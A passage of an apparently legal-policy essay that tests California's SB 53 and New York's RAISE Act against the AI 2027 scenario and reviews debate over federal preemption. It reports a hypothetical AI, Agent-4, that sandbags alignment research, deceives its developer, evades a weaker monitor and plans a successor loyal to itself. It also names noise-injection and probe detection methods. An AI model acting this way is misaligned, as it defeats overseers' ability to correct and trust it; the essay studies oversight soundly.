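The summary could still matter because it would go to Cal OES and DFS, whose officials don't work for the president. In the scenario, apart from Chinese spies, about 250 people know what Agent-2 can do. Of these, 200 work at OpenBrain and 50 are federal officials from the White House, the AI Safety Institute, the Departments of Defense and Energy, and the federal cybersecurity agency. None are state officials. New York's office could pass the information on to others, but California's would have trouble doing so.

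OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense might stop even the summaries it sends to California. After seeing Agent-2 in February, the president adds security requirements to the contract. If these forbid OpenBrain to discuss Agent-2 with anyone outside the small group that knows about it, the contract would override SB 53, and the company could legally stop sending the summaries. The scenario doesn't give the terms, and a court might still require a summary that left out the secret parts. But a company could escape some of its state duties by working closely with the federal government, and it would be most likely to do so when its models were most powerful.

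By March, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at thirty times human speed. Its safety team starts trying to align the model in April. California's attorney general could object that OpenBrain should have reviewed the risks before using the model so extensively, but would first have to learn that Agent-3 exists.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but has defined deployment as release outside the company. As a result, the British government knows nothing about Agent-3 in May 2027. The two state laws have the same weakness, because California and New York wrote nearly the same definition into them after the scenario was published.

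### The report on Agent-3-mini

The laws work best in July, when OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and less capable version of Agent-3. OpenBrain has given outside evaluators one week with the model. One evaluator trains it further on public data about biological weapons and finds that it can then give amateurs alarmingly good instructions.

If the weapons test was part of an assessment under OpenBrain's framework, the company's transparency report must summarize the result. OpenBrain could truthfully add that the model strongly resists attempts to bypass its safeguards while running on the company's servers, but it could not claim that the model is harmless.

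A reader of this report would learn something important, especially about what might happen if someone stole the weights. But OpenBrain could release Agent-3-mini while the evaluators had only preliminary results, and it could describe the model accurately without saying how much better Agent-3 is.

### Is Agent-4's deception a critical safety incident?

In the scenario, Agent-4 is deceiving OpenBrain. It deliberately does poor work on the small part of alignment research that might expose it, and it plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company's specification.

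In September, the company knows much less. OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to test Agent-4 and finds that copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks when random noise disrupts their workings, as if they had been failing on purpose. Probes that read the model's internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. But the probes sometimes give false alarms, and the evidence is circumstantial. Alignment researchers circulate a memo arguing for concern, while OpenBrain's leaders worry about losing their lead.

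OpenBrain owes an incident report only if Agent-4 has used deceptive techniques against it. Deliberately failing at a task while appearing to try would count. The noise experiment is decent evidence that this happened. The probes are weaker evidence, because a model can think about deception without deceiving anyone.

The deception must also serve to subvert OpenBrain's "controls or monitoring". Agent-4 has spoiled research that could have led to better monitors, but it has not switched off a monitor or falsified a log. OpenBrain's best defense is to argue that the law protects only the controls a company already has. That reading would exclude one of the most dangerous things a model could do, so a court might well reject it, particularly if OpenBrain was using the research to decide whether to trust Agent-4.

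OpenBrain might also rely on the exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception. But the noise experiment is designed to detect deliberate failure rather than provoke it. The exception shouldn't apply if the tasks came from Agent-4's ordinary research, though it might if the testers invented them as a trap. The scenario doesn't specify where the tasks came from.

An increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to satisfy in the Hugging Face case, but it is easier to satisfy here. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and is due to design the next model. If it is working against the company, it has an unusually good chance of escaping human control. Some at OpenBrain respond that Agent-3 is watching it in secure data centers, but Agent-3 is much less capable and can't understand the internal language Agent-4 thinks in.

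Agent-4's actual conduct therefore probably meets the definition. Whether OpenBrain has to report it depends on what the company knows. In New York, facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred are enough, and a memo from the company's own specialists probably contains them. If the memo circulates on 15 September, the report would be due on 18 September. In California, the reporting period starts when the company discovers the incident. OpenBrain could say that it has discovered only odd test results, and a company that does only what the law strictly requires would probably file nothing there.

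California is more likely to learn about Agent-4 through the quarterly summary. The memo assesses the danger of continuing to use the model, so OpenBrain could hardly deny that it is an assessment of risk from internal use. OpenBrain's summary might read: "Some staff have raised concerns about a model in internal use. The evidence is inconclusive, and monitoring continues." It would arrive on 30 September, when OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

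Officials who rely on the company's own account may also be reading what the model under suspicion helped write. By September, Agent-4 has significant control over OpenBrain's daily operations, and the legal staff would plausibly use it to prepare their filings. Neither law tells companies to keep a model from working on reports about itself.

### Is the leaker protected?

In October someone gives the memo to the *New York Times*, whose headline calls Agent-4 "out of Control". The scenario identifies the source only as an insider. An alignment researcher who helped write the memo would be a covered employee under SB 53, but neither that law nor New York's general whistleblower law would protect them for going to a newspaper.

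The researcher could instead have gone to California's attorney general, perhaps through the state's whistleblower hotline, which SB 53 opens to these reports. The memo's evidence would probably have given the researcher the reasonable cause the law requires. The attorney general could then have alerted the governor, the legislature or federal officials. But the public might have learned only that somebody had complained, in the attorney general's anonymized yearly report on such complaints, due in early 2028.

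So the legally safer choice might have left the public uninformed for months, but the researcher could have lost their career by informing everyone.

Two other parts of SB 53 could weaken the protection for a report to the attorney general. If OpenBrain's defense contract forbids staff to discuss Agent-4, the company could argue that the contract overrides the employee's right to report. The law also excludes risks from lawful federal activity. This exclusion probably doesn't apply in September, because OpenBrain develops Agent-4 itself. It becomes more plausible in October, when the White House sets up a committee of officials and executives to manage the company jointly.

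Some potential whistleblowers would already be gone. In May, the government requires security clearances for work on OpenBrain's models, and the company sidelines or fires employees who sympathize with AI safety because it fears they might talk. SB 53 forbids retaliation against an employee "for disclosing" information, but these employees haven't disclosed anything. They could argue that the firings amount to a policy that prevents disclosure, which the law also forbids. OpenBrain would reply that it was carrying out a federal contract.

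### The same events under the authors' demands

Suppose that OpenBrain also meets the near-term demands of Kokotajlo and his group, and that its safety plan lists self-copying and automated research as major capabilities. The table compares when the public would learn of each event. For the two laws, it includes what the public learns in the story from OpenBrain's announcements and the leak.

| Event | Public learns under the two laws | Public learns under the demands | Difference |
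|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 could survive and copy itself | October at the earliest, if the leak leads to wider disclosure | January, from a notice of the capability | At least 9 months |
| China steals Agent-2 | No date | No date; the authorities hear within days | None for the public |
| Agent-3 automates coding | July, if the AGI announcement makes it clear | March, from a notice of the capability | 4 months |
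| OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini | July | July | None |
| Agent-4 may be working against OpenBrain | October, from the leak | September, from the updated safety case | 1 month |

The transparency demands would help most in January, when there is still time for a long argument about whether a company should use a model like Agent-2 to build its successor. In the scenario, OpenBrain's American rivals ask for regulation in July, but by then OpenBrain has the president's support. Under the demands, the rivals would have known six months earlier what they were competing with.

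One month's notice about Agent-4 is more significant than it seems by comparison, because OpenBrain's algorithms are improving at about fifty times the normal rate and make roughly four years of ordinary progress in that month.

OpenBrain would also have to report how much AI was speeding up its research. In the scenario, AI multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 3 in January, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. An outsider could learn more about what was coming from those five numbers than from the whole report on Agent-3-mini. Officials in the story can easily dismiss a speedup of two or three times as the equivalent of good assistants, and they grasp what is happening only in August. If the figures had been published, they could at least have seen that the speedup was growing. The state laws don't expressly require any of these figures, even in the confidential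 summaries.

The demand for outside access might matter most. Only ten alignment researchers know about Agent-2, according to the footnotes that Manuel reproduced. Many of the ten thousand outsiders Kokotajlo wants to let in would be less skilled than OpenBrain's staff, and Agent-4 recognizes most tests. But when it expects experiments with noise and deliberately fails at some other tasks so that its failures in alignment research won't stand out, it guesses wrong about which tasks the testers will use for comparison. Experiments run independently by thousands of people would be harder for Agent-4 to anticipate.

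The theft shows a gap in the demands themselves, since none requires OpenBrain to tell the public that a foreign government has its best model. A duty to inform the authorities changes little, apart from bringing in the states, because OpenBrain tells the White House about the theft immediately. The published safety case might reveal something, because OpenBrain could no longer claim that nobody else had the weights, but it could redact the reason for the change.

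The AI Futures Project also recommends checking whether everyone in a scenario is following their own interests. The January notice looks less certain on that test, because OpenBrain's leaders want to keep Agent-2 secret. If they had to announce the safety team's findings, they might have told the team to study something else.

### How much depends on the story

AI 2027 describes one possible future, and the result depends heavily on details such as its pace. The AI Futures Project thought that the year's progress could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At five times the speed, the nine months from January to October would shrink to less than two, and the whole crisis could begin and end between two quarterly summaries. At a fifth of the speed, the same events would take almost four years, long enough for the states to receive about fifteen rounds of summaries and publish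 several yearly reports, and for legislators to change the law.

Finding the evidence against Agent-4 also took some luck. The group considers it very plausible that nobody would catch such a model, in which case there would be no memo to report or leak. But it expects misalignment would be much easier to notice if the models still reasoned mostly in honest English. The evidence might then be clear enough that California law would require even a reluctant company to report it.

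*AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind. In an alternative story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), two American companies trail OpenBrain by only one month. State officials would then receive summaries from three companies with similar models, and might notice if one left out a danger that the others described.

The dates have also changed. The scenario's writers chose 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo said his own median at publication was 2028 and recalled that his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2030 or 2032. In July 2025, the group revised its model, moving its median for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research is now the end of 2028.

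With that date, the events of September 2027 would move to around December 2028, and the safety team would make its discovery about Agent-2 around April 2028. More law would be in force by then. Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028, and New York's office would have had more than a year to write rules. An auditor might find that OpenBrain had put Agent-3 to work before assessing it.

Disclosure, whenever it comes, changes what happens only if somebody acts on it. One reader of the group's essay on scenario scrutiny argued that every scenario contains unstated assumptions about who is allowed to decide and who can overrule them. In AI 2027, the president learns about Agent-2 in February, months before the public, and holds off on major action. Congress is too slow, divided and poorly informed to stop OpenBrain, and earlier notice would fix only the lack of information.

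The October leak leads Congress to issue subpoenas, foreign governments to demand a pause, and the White House to tighten its control over OpenBrain. But both of the scenario's endings come after the leak. People stay in control in the ending where OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, and lose control in the one where it keeps using the model.

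## Whether the two laws are enough

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets an official stop a company from developing or using a dangerous model. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this in November 2025, writing that SB 53 would not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it found in a model already on the market. This is slightly too strong, because a company has to follow its own framework, which may commit it to act, although the company can rewrite that commitment.

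Few people on any side call the laws sufficient. ARI notes that Newsom himself said SB 53 "does a little, not enough". People disagree about whether the laws are a good start and whether states should be writing them at all.

### Supporters

Supporters mostly defend the laws as a source of information. When SB 53 was awaiting Newsom's signature, Sen. Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* collected endorsements, including one from Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit. He expected the bill to supply the evidence people need to decide AI policy. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes California as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation.

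Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step" but write that more should follow. They want California to ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. Their report is partly a defense of the approach by people who designed it, since one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led Newsom's working group. He has since joined Anthropic.

Some of the laws' strongest backers wanted more than the two laws require. Wiener, Bores and Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told Mission Local after the Hugging Face attack that vetoing SB 1047 had been a mistake. Anthropic supported SB 53 and has since proposed stricter rules.

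### Critics who want more

ARI found four things missing from SB 53: a way to verify compliance, minimum standards, a way to keep the law up to date, and emergency powers. Its concern about updating was mainly about a federal version of the law, which some people in Congress wanted. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend SB 53 fairly easily, whereas a federal law could stay out of date for years. ARI praised the RAISE Act for requiring reasonable safeguards, but New York has since removed that requirement.

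Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes the light touch of SB 53 but doubts that it requires enough of an unwilling company. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, whose framework describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms, even though Elon Musk often warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Bullock thinks the framework complies with the law. New York could in theory demand more by rule, but Bullock expects practical and constitutional limits to hinder a New York financial regulator in supervising software companies in California.

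*California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (Stanford Law School, 2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability, and found only "partial or vague alignment."

The AI Futures Project gave the two state bills qualified praise in 2025, before legislators weakened them, so that praise isn't an assessment of the current laws.

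### Critics who want fewer rules, or only federal ones

The trade groups that opposed SB 53 worried about cost, and many opponents of state AI laws also fear a patchwork of slightly different requirements from state to state. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law predicted in *Welcome to the AITX Community AI Policy Update* that SB 53, although it spares start-ups, would speed up the adoption of similar laws elsewhere and so discourage innovation.

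Other states have followed, as Frazier predicted, but so far the three state laws are similar enough that complying with all of them takes little extra work. The objection would be much stronger if twenty states each added its own requirement.

A better argument for federal rules is that states can't regulate AI well. Bullock points out that the federal government has far more technical staff and money for complicated regulation, and that only it can handle national security. It also needs time to build expertise. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock thinks the government was apparently surprised and had to improvise with powers meant for other purposes. SB 53 had been in force for five months by then, so disclosure under state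 law evidently hadn't prepared the federal government.

People who prefer federal rules to state ones may still want strong regulation. Ro Khanna, one of eight members of Congress who urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, told Mission Local that he did not regret doing so. He wants a federal AI Safety Institute with the power to regulate reinforcement learning.

### The "first step" argument

The case for modest disclosure laws as a first step has three premises:

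1. Even weak disclosure rules produce evidence about AI risks.
2. That evidence leads to better laws.
3. There is enough time to pass those laws before the worst risks arrive.

The first premise is partly true. Because OpenAI had to follow a published framework, the Midas Project could accuse it of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex. But most of what the public learned about misbehaving agents in 2026 came from what companies chose to disclose, and the public can't read what they send to Cal OES.

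Legislators have already built on SB 53, and this supports the second premise. Illinois added audits, and Bullock found that a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, copied some of SB 53's transparency rules almost word for word. So far, though, SB 53 has helped legislators more by giving them text to build on than by giving them evidence. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the federal draft, said the cyber capabilities that Anthropic itself had announced for its Mythos model persuaded her to support the draft.

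A weak law can also make a stronger one seem less urgent. After the Hugging Face attack, Mission Local asked Newsom's office about the SB 1047 veto. A spokesperson replied that the governor had since signed SB 53, which was "designed to be updated".

People who expect AI to automate AI research within a few years would reject the third premise. Suppose California's legislators wait for the first Cal OES report in January 2027 and then move as fast as they did with SB 53. The governor would sign a stronger law in September 2027, and it would take effect in January 2028. In *AI 2027*, the evidence against Agent-4 leaks in October 2027, before the law would take effect. If AI research is fully automated at the end of 2028, which is Kokotajlo's current median estimate, the law would have been in force for about a year.

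New York would be later still, because its first yearly report is due in January 2028. If both houses passed a bill that June and it took as long to come into force as the RAISE Act did, it would start in January 2030, a year after Kokotajlo's median forecast. This inference about the two laws is not his. Someone who expects full automation in 2040 can accept the same timetable without alarm, because there would be time for many more rounds of legislation before then.

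Legislators don't have to wait for yearly reports, because they already have plenty of evidence from the events of 2026. New York's office can also write rules without a new statute, but neither law requires anyone to act faster.

Supporters can reply that nothing stronger could have passed. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and even its much weaker successor met quiet resistance from technology companies, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. CSIS likewise found that, across the states up to June 2026, the strictest bills on frontier AI failed to win enough support, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. Someone who expected advanced AI soon had good reason to prefer SB 53 to nothing.

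I think this reply justifies passing SB 53 in 2025, but it doesn't show that legislators can't do better now. Illinois has since required audits, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. The delay also lost valuable time. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would "very roughly" have sped up state AI policy by two years, which is about the time left until Kokotajlo's median date.

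### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

SB 53 doesn't require companies to monitor unreleased models. Unlike SB 53's rule on loss of control, OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident doesn't require an injury. It covers conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and expose its confidential information, which closely matches the Hugging Face attack. It would not cover the theft of a model's weights or a model secretly sabotaging its own developer's research, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*.

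The request was also a change of position for OpenAI. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposed that a federal law require reports of incidents involving *deployed* models. That rule would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents were in a test.

Some observers suspect that the request serves OpenAI's own interests. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could become a "moat" protecting established companies, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring. He added that the safeguards might still be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules a year earlier, telling Newsom that large companies can absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often can't.

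How much the change would hurt smaller companies depends on which companies it covers. If legislators applied the monitoring duty only to large frontier developers, as SB 53 does with its heavier duties, a start-up with $80 million in revenue would be exempt. But such a start-up could also train a model capable of breaking into other companies' computer systems, so exempting it would reduce safety.

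OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, and there is no public sign that legislators took it up before the session ended. Neither Newsom's office nor Wiener's answered Politico's questions about it. Legislators can next consider it in the 2027 session.

Even if California agrees, OpenAI doesn't want the state's rules to last. Under the strategy it calls "reverse federalism", states first develop similar laws, Congress turns them into a national one, and the national law then overrides state laws on the same risks. Calvin joked that the strategy sounded "kinda like normal federalism", but he welcomed the request.

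### Where federal preemption stands

A federal law can **preempt**, or override, state laws. As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but the White House and some members of Congress have been trying to change that since 2025.

In 2025 Congress dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to preempt such laws that November, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

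In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". By June it was offering to support online safety bills in exchange for preemption of state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, 2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be invalid where it conflicts with federal regulation.

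The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The courts haven't settled the question. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's law, but the state replaced it with a milder one before any court ruled.

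The most important bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the kind of statute the act aims to preempt. The act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. California could argue that its obligations aren't new, but the summary makes it fairly clear that the sponsors intend to preempt them.

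If the bill passed as introduced, the two state laws would probably lose their frameworks, transparency reports, confidential summaries and incident reports. SB 53's whistleblower rules would have a good chance of surviving, because they fall outside the three areas. Companies would then face federal duties that are stricter in several ways:

| | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
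|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards for frameworks | Almost none | Set by federal rule |
| Yearly compliance audit | No | Large developers |
| Outside judgment of whether precautions are adequate | No | The very largest developers |
| Report of stolen weights when nobody is hurt | No | Yes, according to the summary |
| Power to suspend a model | No | Commerce Department, if a catastrophe is imminent |
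| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million, then $3 million, in New York | $1 million per violation per day for most duties |

A company that failed to file a required report for 90 days could owe $90 million under the federal bill, if a court treated the failure as one continuing violation. Under SB 53, it could owe $1 million. The federal bill would also define a large developer partly by its AI spending, with a revenue threshold of only $50 million, so it could cover a heavily funded laboratory that keeps its best models for internal use and sells little.

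Bullock had judged the earlier Great American AI Act harmful on balance, despite calling it the best federal framework yet proposed. For three years it would have preempted any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, including stronger laws that states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower, and several advocates quoted by Capitol Releases welcomed the change.

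In November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep or pass more protective rules. If Congress set a seven-day deadline for incident reports, for example, New York's 72-hour deadline would stand, but federal law would override California's 15-day deadline. The comparison would be harder if a state law required faster reporting but weaker audits than the federal law, and courts might have to decide which one protects people more.

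The bill has been in committee since July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced in the next one, where Democrats will control the House. The RAISE Act will therefore almost certainly take effect on 1 January as planned.

The choice between the two versions of preemption strongly affects whether states could enact the AI 2027 authors' demands. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention public notice of new capabilities inside companies, published safety cases or published model specifications. The version introduced in July would probably bar states from requiring safety cases, because that would be a transparency obligation, while floor preemption would allow it.
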